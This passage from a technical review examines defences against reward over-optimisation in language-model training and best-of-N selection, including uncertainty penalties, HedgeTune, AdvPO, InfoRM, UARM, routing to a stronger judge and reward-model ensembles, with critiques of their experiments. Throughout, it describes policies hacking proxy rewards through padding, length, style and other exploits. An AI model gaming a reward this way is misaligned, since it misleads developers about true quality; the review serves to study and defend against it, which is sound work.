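| 0.4 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

Settings of 0.6 and 0.8 gave similar results on GSM8K, so λ did not need precise tuning there. Both are strong penalties. If the weights on u and the reward are λ and 1 − λ, a λ of 0.8 counts u four times as heavily as the reward. The best setting also depends on the task, since ignoring the reward altogether worked best on the other two benchmarks. A developer would need some checked answers from each kind of task to find the best setting for it.

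Random features reduced the fall in performance at large N but never raised the peak. An unusual response is therefore not necessarily a bad one, and the reward model's own features seem to capture more of the differences that matter.

Predictors that copied the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of the simplified networks, but using them for the penalty gave lower accuracy at N = 512: 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simplified networks. The researchers suggest that a powerful predictor also learns to predict the features of unfamiliar responses, which makes u small where it should be large.

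The paper also proves that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model. Each response is a list of normally distributed features, and the true reward depends on only a few of them. The reward model weights these correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant features. If the relevant and irrelevant parts of the score have equal variance, best-of-N obtains on average 71% of the best true reward among its candidates, whatever the value of N. With caution, the gap between the reward obtained and the best available stays bounded as N grows, while the best available reward grows with √(log N), so the share obtained approaches 100%.

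The proof only partly explains the experiments. In its model, true reward never falls as N increases, so it does not reproduce the main problem in the experiments. It also assumes that the irrelevant features are absent from the predictor's training data, which allows u to isolate them. In the experiments, the same language model wrote both the training responses and the candidates, so any irrelevant features would have varied in both.

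### Capping the weights

InferenceTimePessimism caps how much more likely any response can become. Huang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, on the more advanced problems of MATH, and on mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They generated 20,000 responses per problem and drew repeated subsamples from them.

The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single response from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model. Each cell gives InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-N second. The four reward models run from 1.4 billion parameters to 7 billion.

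| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight of the 12 comparisons. Many of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, and the two reported error ranges were separate only for the weakest reward model on GSM8K. In that case, best-of-N made the language model's performance worse, while InferenceTimePessimism left it roughly unchanged. With Llama-RM, best-of-N was slightly ahead on all three tasks.

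The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism. The researchers chose the best value of its setting β for each case but fixed best-of-N at N = 8,192, where over-optimisation is likely to be worst. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with this work, reports that InferenceTimePessimism struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most combinations of language model and reward model. The main practical advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that a large N does little harm once β is set.

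Huang and colleagues expect larger gains when a grader checks the whole proof instead of the final answer, because best-of-N is nearly optimal for right-or-wrong answers but may not be for whole proofs.

### Choosing how many responses to draw

Much of the damage comes from drawing too many responses, so a developer could tune N directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for this called HedgeTune. It requires a sample of responses with both their proxy and true rewards, and an answer key can supply the true rewards.

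HedgeTune first replaces each proxy reward with its rank q, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let t(q) be the average true reward at rank q. Since the winner's rank has density N q^(N−1), best-of-N has an expected true reward of

F(N) = ∫ t(q) N q^(N−1) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

At a peak, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

∫ t(q) (1 + N log q) q^(N−1) dq = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds the answer to a whole number. For example, suppose a response's chance of being correct equals its rank for ranks up to 0.95 and is zero above that. Accuracy is then F(N) = N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1), which is 45% at N = 1, peaks at 62% at N = 4 and falls below 4% at N = 64.

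Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that F(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which would make the search safe, but the theorem needs a further condition, such as that t(q) rises and then falls. Suppose instead that responses are correct if their rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and wrong otherwise. Accuracy then rises to 61% at N = 3, drops to about 5% near N = 45 and climbs above 99% by N = 5,000. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss the much higher accuracy at large N.

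The procedure also works for two variants of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high rewards, and Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates. The main experiments used a simulated reward error and a gold model instead of checkable answers. When the simulated proxy reward was wrong for the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-N gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

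HedgeTune needs the true reward of every response in its calibration sample, but a developer's logs may contain only one response per prompt, with a record of whether it succeeded. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the accuracy of best-of-N from such logs in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. They draw more responses to each prompt and use the reward model to find the logged response's rank q among them, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Best-of-N makes that response N q^(N−1) times as likely as the reference policy does, so they weight its outcome by that factor. At N = 8, the weight is 3.8 for a response at rank 0.9 and 0.06 for one at rank 0.5. To reduce the noise, they also predict which responses are correct and use the weighted outcomes to adjust for errors in those predictions.

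Choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy is risky because the estimates are noisy. The researchers' safer rule computes a lower confidence bound on the gain over N = 1 for every candidate N, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. This applies pessimism to the choice of N, whereas an uncertainty penalty applies it to each response.

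They tested the rules on GSM8K with three language models and two reward models. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over a single response, in percentage points.

| Reward model | Language model | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | 4.23 | 4.51 | 3.98 |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
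| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 |

For Qwen with the OASST reward model, the best choice was not to select at all. Choosing the N with the highest estimate gave a harmful N in 73% of runs, and using the lower bound instead reduced this to 14%. For Llama, the figures were 53% and 12%. The lower bound's rates still exceed the intended 5% because the guarantee applies only with enough data. At N = 256, a few logged responses carry nearly all the weight, so 3,973 prompts provide about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones.

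With the Skywork reward model, there was no over-optimisation up to N = 256, and the cautious rule lost 0.9 to 3.1 points. Changing the reward model improved results far more than any rule for choosing N did. For Llama at N = 256, the change turned a loss of half a point into a gain of 16 points.

*From Curiosity to Caution* used the same language model and benchmark but did find over-optimisation with two Skywork reward models, and the OASST model outperformed both. Those Skywork models had about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, while the one Schweisthal and colleagues used had 1.7 billion. The size of the reward model may explain the disagreement, but so may differences in the prompts or in how strictly each program checked the answer format.

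### Training on the highest and lowest scores

A developer can also filter the responses that reinforcement learning uses. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, found that a reward model for code was more reliable at high and low rewards than at moderate ones. Their method generates several responses to each prompt, ranks them by reward and passes only some of them to PPO. The most promising filter picks either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked response, with equal probability.

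They compared filters by how well a straight line predicted correctness from the reward. They grouped responses with similar rewards, averaged the correctness within each group, and computed R², the share of the variation between groups that the line explained. For the policy before reinforcement learning, R² was 0.886 without a filter, 0.952 with a filter that used the best and worst responses, 0.922 with one that used the best response and random others, and 0.454 with one that used only the best.

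These figures do not show that individual rewards were more accurate after filtering, because R² also depends on how widely the rewards vary. Suppose correctness equals the reward plus noise with a variance of 1. If the rewards have a variance of 4, R² is 0.8. With the same noise, keeping only the highest and lowest rewards might raise their variance to 9 and R² to 0.9, while keeping only the highest might lower the variance to 0.5 and R² to 0.33. A wide gap between rewards can still help training, because noise is less likely to reverse the order of the two responses.

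The evaluation used real test cases on 164 Python problems from HumanEval and 378 from MBPP. The researchers also collected a harder set of 160 problems from LeetCode programming contests, with 100 tests for each. Zhang and colleagues report the best results among models with 7 billion parameters, with gains of 7.9% on HumanEval, 0.7% on MBPP and 10.0% on the contest problems. The filter also improved results on two sets of Chinese school mathematics problems.

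Keeping the highest-scoring responses need not conflict with the evidence on over-optimisation, because the reliability test used only ten responses per problem, and taking the best of ten is far weaker selection than taking the best of 512. The filter uses the reward itself to measure reliability, so it would keep an exploit with a very high score. It helps more with noise in ordinary rewards than with the rare, large errors that a strong optimiser finds.

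### Does a cautious starting policy help?

*Pessimism's Paradox* tests whether a policy that stays close to its reference model in one stage of training is less prone to over-optimisation in the next. The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, using three strengths of the KL constraint (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then trained each resulting policy by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, using the mean score of three reward models as the proxy reward, and measured the true reward by exact-answer accuracy.

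To measure reward hacking, the researchers divide the average proxy reward at each step by the absolute value of its starting level, do the same for accuracy, and subtract the second ratio from the first. They then sum this gap over the steps where it is positive. The total rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the first-stage constraint became stronger. They conclude that conservative training makes later reward hacking worse.

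Three conditions are too few to establish a trend. They can fall into six orders, two of which are perfectly increasing or decreasing, so a perfect trend would appear a third of the time even if the constraint had no effect. The smallest possible two-sided p-value for the rank correlation is therefore 1/3, but the paper reports one below 0.05. It also reports no repeated runs, which would show how much the totals vary by chance.

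The second-stage KL penalty also differed among the three policies. It was proportional to the first-stage β, which was 7.7 times as large in the most conservative condition as in the least. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the starting policy from that of the penalty.

The proposed explanation is also weak. The researchers argue that a strong constraint reduces the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, and so leaves it fewer ways to make real improvements. But all three policies had nearly the same entropy after the first stage, between 0.81 and 0.82. During the second stage, the most conservative policy gained a little entropy, while the least conservative one lost some. In the appendix proof, the researchers conclude that entropy rises or stays the same as β increases, the opposite of the proposition they set out to prove.

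The most serious problem is that the measure divides the reward by its starting value. A Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, so this ratio depends on an arbitrary constant. If the average reward rises from 0.1 to 1.1, the ratio is 11. Adding 1 to every score changes that to a rise from 1.1 to 2.1, and the ratio drops to 1.9.

A similar problem arises when accuracy starts at or near zero. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about minus 3 million. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to each denominator to avoid division by zero, so a rise in accuracy from zero to about 36% would produce a gap of that size. If that happened, measured accuracy improved substantially in the run with the lowest hacking total, and the total is a poor measure of how far the run exploited the proxy.

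The researchers also trained on prompts from the GSM8K test set, but did not use its answers as a training reward. The second stage maximised the mean of the three reward models without penalising their disagreement, so the experiment does not test whether an uncertainty penalty would have helped.

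## Experiments judged by people and by language models

No program can check whether advice is useful or a summary reads well, so studies of open-ended answers use judgments by people or a strong language model as the true reward. These judgments cost more than a gold model's scores, so researchers tend to compare only a few finished policies on a few hundred prompts. Such comparisons rarely show whether a defence raised peak quality or only prevented a later decline.

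### Pessimism about the policy's average

Zhang and colleagues call their method of training against the worst plausible reward model Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO). All the reward models in the plausible set share the same embeddings and differ only in the final layer's weights, φ. If φ̂ stands for the trained weights and M for the matrix used in last-layer uncertainty, the set contains every φ that satisfies

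(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

This lets the weights move only slightly in directions that the training data cover well, and much further in directions that the data rarely cover. A larger b makes the method more pessimistic.

Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. With weights φ, the policy's average lead over the reference responses is gᵀφ. The policy maximises this lead, minus the usual KL penalty, against an imaginary adversary that picks the φ with the smallest lead. Solving the adversary's problem leaves the policy with a lead of

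gᵀφ̂ − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

AdvPO therefore still subtracts an uncertainty penalty, but it computes the uncertainty of the average embedding, whereas an ordinary penalty averages the uncertainties of the individual responses. For the same b, the ordinary penalty is always at least as large, because deviations in opposite directions cancel only when the embeddings are averaged first.

For example, suppose that M is the identity matrix, b = 1 and φ̂ = (2, 0). The policy produces two responses equally often, and their embeddings differ from the reference average by (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each difference has an uncertainty of √5, or about 2.24, so penalising the responses separately turns a predicted lead of 2 into −0.24. The average difference is (1, 0), which has an uncertainty of 1, so AdvPO gives the policy a lead of 1. The second feature doesn't affect AdvPO's result because any weight on it that lowers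 one response's reward raises the other's equally.

The proof shows that AdvPO is less conservative, but that does not make it better, since a developer could make an ordinary penalty less conservative by reducing its weight. The cancellation also protects only the average, whereas a user sees only one response. Under the plausible weights (2, −1), one response in the example has no lead and the other has a lead of 4.

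### How much the reference answers contributed

In tests against a gold model, AdvPO kept the gold reward high on dialogue and summarisation, while PPO over-optimised on both. Zhang and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human comparisons and compared the resulting policies. The comparisons came from Anthropic's dialogue data and the TL;DR set of Reddit summaries.

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. If it chose the same answer both times, that verdict was used. If its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives AdvPO's results as percentages on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts. The remainder are ties.

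| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 18.0 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 39.0 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74.0 | 17.0 |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36.0 | 24.5 | 67.0 | 30.0 |
| Penalty from three smaller reward models | 43.0 | 30.5 | 77.0 | 20.0 |
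| Penalty from five sets of adapters | 65.5 | 19.0 | 84.0 | 16.0 |

Much of AdvPO's large lead on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. AdvPO beat both ordinary PPO and its own variant without reference answers by 57 points, but it beat PPO with the same reference answers by only 16, with a margin of error of about 19 points on 100 prompts. The confidence region may therefore have added little on its own, although these results compare the variant with ordinary PPO only indirectly, through their win rates against AdvPO.

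The researchers also used different rules to choose the final version of each policy. For PPO, they took the version with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which is the score that over-optimisation inflates. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. Some of AdvPO's advantage may come from this rule, which a developer could apply to ordinary PPO without changing its objective.

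The last-layer penalty on each response beat ordinary PPO by 6.5 points on dialogue and 20 on summaries. It beat the penalty from an ensemble of three smaller reward models by 8.5 and 38 points, so the ensemble may have been worse than no defence. Ono and colleagues also tested an ensemble of smaller models, and it did worse than no defence on summarisation.

### Distance in a compressed representation

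Last-layer uncertainty depends on embeddings that a standard reward model learns without any pressure to discard irrelevant detail. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, add that pressure. Their reward model, InfoRM, turns each response into a short list of numbers, drawn from normal distributions whose means and variances depend on the response. A second network converts the numbers into a reward. Training maximises

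log σ(r_w − r_l) − β (KL_w + KL_l)

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. KL_w and KL_l measure how far the distributions of their numbers lie from standard normal ones, and β sets how strongly training compresses the representation.

For a number with mean m and variance v, the KL divergence is ½(m² + v − 1 − log v). A number that doesn't depend on the response has m = 0 and v = 1, so its divergence is zero. One with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1 has a divergence of 2.7 nats. Because training penalises this divergence, it keeps information about a response only if that information improves the prediction of human preferences enough to outweigh the penalty. This should remove features that matter little to people, but it cannot remove every misleading one. If people in the comparison data usually chose the longer answer, length helps to predict their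 choices, so training may keep it.

During reinforcement learning, Miao and colleagues subtract γD from the reward, where γ sets the strength of the penalty and D is the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the response's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's representations. The distance is in units of standard deviations. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another 0.5, a shift of 2 is a distance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Like the caution method for best-of-N, this measures how unusual a response is for the reference policy, so it can penalise an unusual response even if the comparison data cover it well.

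One test of whether the distance identifies exploits used GPT-4 to label responses as hacked if they showed known symptoms, such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the hacked responses lay much further from the reference policy's responses than the normal ones did. Plain Euclidean distance did not clearly separate hacked from normal responses. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so methods that measure distance there may not identify exploits reliably.

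GPT-4 also judged the trained policies. The table gives the win rate of InfoRM with the distance penalty minus its loss rate, in percentage points, against InfoRM with no penalty and InfoRM with a KL penalty.

| Language model | Helpfulness: against no penalty | Helpfulness: against KL penalty | Harmlessness: against no penalty | Harmlessness: against KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0 | 44.0 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
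| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 45.6 | 25.7 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 34.2 | 15.2 | 4.1 |

When training with InfoRM, win rates on helpfulness prompts did not decline even without a penalty, so the distance penalty had little to correct, while the KL penalty limited the policy's improvement. On harmlessness prompts, win rates declined late in training without a penalty, and the distance penalty helped slightly more than the KL penalty. The distance penalty therefore seems to restrict the policy mainly where restriction is useful. A weaker KL penalty might have narrowed the gap on helpfulness, but perhaps with worse results on harmlessness.

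When the researchers used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which made exploits rarer, the distance penalty beat no penalty by only 2.3 points on helpfulness and 8.7 on harmlessness.

Changing the reward model mattered more than adding the penalty. With Llama 2 on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without a penalty beat a standard reward model by 56 points, while the penalty added 22.9 points. Yet the two reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out harmlessness comparisons, at 72.7% and 72.3%, so a developer could have learned little from ordinary accuracy about which one was safer to optimise.

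Miao and colleagues also use the distance to detect reward hacking during training. If the reference policy's representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so about 1% of reference responses should exceed its 99th percentile. The share of the policy's responses above that threshold stayed low early in training and rose sharply once hacked responses became common. A developer could stop training when this share starts to rise, without knowing the true reward.

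### Conformal intervals, step by step

Pan and colleagues propose Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), which estimates an interval for each reward. UARM needs numerical ratings of responses, because a comparison alone does not provide a rating that the interval should contain.

1. Train the reward model to predict K + 1 evenly spaced quantiles of a response's rating, from the lowest to the highest. Use the median as the reward.
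2. Treat the gaps between neighbouring quantiles as K bins, each with about the same probability. For each response in a held-out set, find the smallest m for which the shortest run of m adjacent bins contains the actual rating.
3. Sort these values of m and pick the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the size of the held-out set and α is the acceptable rate of misses. With 999 responses and α = 0.1, this is the 900th smallest.
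4. For each new response, take the shortest run with that many bins. The width of this interval is the reward uncertainty.

For example, suppose K = 4 and the predicted quantiles are 0, 4, 5, 7 and 10. The shortest single bin runs from 4 to 5, the shortest pair from 4 to 7 and the shortest three from 4 to 10. A rating of 6 therefore has m = 2, and a rating of 9 has m = 3. If the third step gives m = 3, a new response with these quantiles gets the interval from 4 to 10, which has a width of 6. A response with quantiles of 6, 7, 7.5, 8 and 9 gets an interval with a width of 2.

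The quantiles come from training with the pinball loss, which penalises underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, it penalises an underestimate nine times as much as an equally large overestimate, so the best prediction is one that 90% of ratings fall below.

The intervals mostly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, meaning how much the ratings of similar responses vary. For a response unlike any in the data, the model has to extrapolate the quantiles, so the interval may still be narrow. The calibration step cannot correct this because it picks one value of m for all responses.

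*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* also predicts reward distributions, but estimates uncertainty from their overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means d apart, a standard measure of overlap is exp(−d²/(8s²)). If d = 2, the overlap is 0.61 for s = 1 and 0.95 for s = 3, so less precise rewards overlap more. But a large d reduces the overlap even if the higher reward is undeserved. With s = 3 and d = 12, the overlap is only 0.14. So if a large overlap counts as uncertainty, an exploit with a very high score can look certain.

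### Reweighting advantages in GRPO

UARM uses the interval widths to shrink the advantages of uncertain responses. It converts each width w into a noise variance, n = (w/z)², where z is 1.645 for 90% intervals. It then subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards, to estimate the variance S of the true rewards. The advantage becomes

S/(S + n) × (r − μ)/√S

where r is the response's reward and μ is the group's mean reward. The first factor is close to 1 for a precise reward and close to 0 for a very noisy one. (The conversion overstates the noise. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so using its full width makes the variance four times too large.)

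For the "brief and practical tip", ordinary GRPO gave the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good answer −0.15. Pan and colleagues explain that a wide interval would bring the padded answer's advantage close to zero. But the good answer's advantage would still be negative, because the padded answer's score still counts fully towards the mean of 9.0, which is above the good answer's score of 8.0.

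The correction can even make training push harder against the good answer. Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The formula then gives the padded answer an advantage of about +0.40, which is smaller than before, and the good answer about −0.22, which is more negative than before. Weighting the mean by the same reliability factors would lower the mean to about 6.1 and make the good answer's advantage positive. If the padded answer's noise variance were 200, the average noise variance would exceed the variance of the rewards, so S and all four advantages would be almost zero.

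The paper has no results from policy training, although its abstract claims less reward hacking and better downstream alignment. Its experiments test only whether narrow intervals identify accurate rewards. On the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, UARM's predictions explained 54% of the variation in helpfulness ratings from the HelpSteer dataset, 79% of the variation in UltraFeedback's overall scores, and 98.5% of the variation in severity ratings from PKU-SafeRLHF. An ordinary model explained 36%, 56% and 85% on a random half, and a deep ensemble explained 40%, 63% and 88% on the half where its uncertainty was lowest.

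These results support UARM as a method of selective prediction on ordinary data, but they do not test the reweighting formula.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A developer can replace an uncertain reward with a better one instead of discarding or shrinking it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send comparisons whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before giving its verdict.

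Their reward model reads two responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards, so no arbitrary constant in the scores affects the uncertainty estimate. The estimate resembles the last-layer Laplace approximation, applied to a pair of responses. It is at least 1 and increases as the pair becomes less like the training comparisons. When the estimate is below the threshold, the system uses the reward model's prediction. When it is above, DeepSeek-R1 picks a winner or declares a tie, which the system records as a reward difference of 2, −2 or 0. This also limits the influence of extreme scores, since an exploit with a 12-point lead could keep a lead of at most 2 after DeepSeek-R1 judged it.

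The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 6,800 comparisons. On its own, it was 87.3% accurate on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style. Sending every pair to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, raised accuracy to 92.3% and 88.1%. The table compares sending the most uncertain pairs with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

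| Benchmark | Judge calls | Accuracy: uncertain pairs | Accuracy: random pairs | Points gained per 100 calls: uncertain pairs | Points gained per 100 calls: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 274 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| RewardBench | 719 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| RewardBench | 1,270 | 91.6% | 89.1% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| RM-Bench | 1,285 | 71.6% | 70.0% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
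| RM-Bench | 3,188 | 76.6% | 73.5% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| RM-Bench | 5,270 | 81.9% | 77.1% | 0.26 | 0.17 |

A call on an uncertain pair was therefore worth at least twice as much as a call on a random pair on RewardBench, and more than 1.5 times as much on RM-Bench. Uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge, but the advantage remained. On RewardBench, the system reached 89.2% in 245 seconds when it sent uncertain pairs, but took 541 seconds to reach 89.1% when it sent random ones.

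These gains came from an uncertainty estimate that predicted errors only weakly. Xu and colleagues report correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 and −0.23 on the two benchmarks. A weak estimate does less harm in routing than in a hard threshold on responses, because wrongly flagging a good response leads to one unnecessary judge call instead of the loss of the response.

The benefit was much smaller after reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 19,000 prompts, with four responses to each. They gave each response an advantage equal to its average reward difference from the other three, so they needed only the pairwise predictions. They tested the trained policy on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks of open-ended prompts in which a GPT-4-series model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. Without routing, the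 policy had a win rate of 28.1% on Arena-Hard and 25.40% on AlpacaEval after an adjustment for length.

| Judge calls in training | Arena-Hard: uncertain pairs | Arena-Hard: random pairs | AlpacaEval: uncertain pairs | AlpacaEval: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7,600 | 28.9% | 26.5% | 26.28% | 25.70% |
| About 10,700 | 28.9% | 27.7% | 26.34% | 25.14% |
| About 21,000 | 29.8% | 28.5% | 26.45% | 25.98% |

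Routing uncertain pairs to the judge did better than routing random pairs in all six comparisons. But 21,000 judge calls raised the Arena-Hard win rate by only 1.7 points over no routing, or 0.08 points per 1,000 calls, and the confidence intervals are about ±2 points. Two of the policies trained with random routing scored lower on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without a judge, one of them by 1.6 points. Better labels alone would be unlikely to lower the score, so some of the variation is probably noise. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, the policy scored 7.65 without routing and between 7.63 and 7.71 with uncertain pairs routed.

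The experiment used only one pass through the prompts and does not show how quality changed as optimisation continued. It is evidence that routing improves the training signal, but not that routing prevents over-optimisation.

### Length and style bias in the judges

Swapping the order of two answers cancels a judge's preference for the first position, but not a preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers. In the AdvPO evaluation, people saw a pair only if GPT-4 contradicted itself or declared a tie, so no person would have reviewed a pair where GPT-4 wrongly chose the same answer in both orders because it was longer. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore length when judging dialogue, but it may not have done so. Miao and colleagues also judged each pair in both orders, and relied on GPT-4 for both the win rates and the labels of hacked responses.

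A modest bias toward longer answers could produce some of the reported leads. Suppose two policies are equally good, but a judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time. If one policy writes the longer answer on 80% of prompts, it wins 56% of comparisons and loses 44%. This 12-point lead is about as large as AdvPO's lead over PPO on dialogue.

The bias can also make a defence look less effective than it is. Padding is a common form of over-optimisation, so a judge that favours padded answers will overrate the undefended policy. Without the lengths of the answers, it is hard to tell whether a win rate is too high or too low.

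Xu and colleagues report answer lengths and length-adjusted win rates for AlpacaEval. With about 21,000 judge calls on uncertain pairs, the policy's unadjusted win rate was 1.56 points higher than without routing. Adjusting for length reduced the gain by about a third, to 1.05 points. The average answer grew only from 2,142 to 2,167 characters, and the original model's answers were longer than either, at 2,304. Length therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

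Style is harder to adjust for. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more appealing style, Xu and colleagues' reward model was right only 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, so it is a much better source of labels for such pairs. But it scored 94.0% on the easy part, so style still caused errors fairly often. A policy trained on its labels could learn to exploit this weakness, and a judge with a similar bias would count the result as an improvement.

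### Use in production training

Researchers at ByteDance, Xiaohongshu and Amazon co-wrote the papers on AdvPO, UARM and routing. None of the papers reports using its method to train a commercial model, and the largest model any of the teams trained had 13 billion parameters. Amazon's published Rufus-Air recipe instead limits reward hacking by leaving the preference reward until the end of training.

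Routing may be the easiest of these methods to adopt, since several recent training recipes already use generative judges. Its main benefit would then be to save money, because developers could let a cheaper reward model handle the comparisons it is confident about instead of having the judge assess every response. However, the policy could then exploit any comparison in which the reward model was confident but wrong.

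## Errors that every reward model in the ensemble shares

A reward model can be confident and wrong, and comparing it with other reward models does not help if they are all wrong in the same way. To see why, write the score from ensemble member k as

r_k(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(x, y) + e_k(x, y)

Suppose ensemble member k scores a response as r* + b + e_k, where r* is the true reward, b is the error that all members share on that response, and e_k is the member's own error. Averaging the members' scores shrinks the individual errors but leaves b unchanged. Subtracting the average from a member's score cancels r* and b, leaving e_k minus the mean of the individual errors. The ensemble's disagreement therefore estimates only the spread of e_k.

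Suppose five reward models all overrate long answers by one point. A short answer should score 7.0 and a long one 6.5. The models give the short answer 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2, and the long one 7.3, 7.4, 7.5, 7.6 and 7.7. Both the mean and the minimum favour the long answer. The standard deviation is 0.16 for both answers, so an uncertainty penalty lowers both scores equally and still picks the long one, as it would with a hundred more models that had the same bias.

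If the errors are independent of one another, the variance of the ensemble's error is Var(b) + Var(e)/K, where b is the error that all K models share and e is each model's own error. Suppose the true reward, b and e are all normally distributed with a variance of 1. With one model, a third of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. Five models raise this to 45%, but no number of models can raise it above 50%.

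### What the scores cannot reveal

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no analysis of the members' scores can recover the shared error b. Adding any amount to a response's true reward and subtracting it from b leaves every score unchanged. In the example, the scores are equally consistent with long answers being one point better than assumed. Telling the two cases apart requires a quality signal from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the errors.

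The paper also estimates how much independent information a panel of judges provides. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, K judges are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5, which implies a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because the researchers measured errors relative to another learned judge, and independent noise in that judge can't be distinguished from an error that the whole panel shares.

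In a separate test, five judges chose among 32 responses to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Selecting by their mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems. Selecting by their minimum score and selecting with an uncertainty penalty each gave 10.8%, which is one more problem. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%, so using the judges' disagreement recovered almost none of the loss. The language model that wrote the responses was very weak, and the result may not carry over to stronger ones.

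### Ensembles with different pretraining

The errors that reward models in an ensemble share depend on what the models have in common. To vary this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task.

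Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and producing helpful dialogue, used human comparisons. The third was to write news summaries that agree with the article, and its reward model was trained to detect whether one text follows from another.

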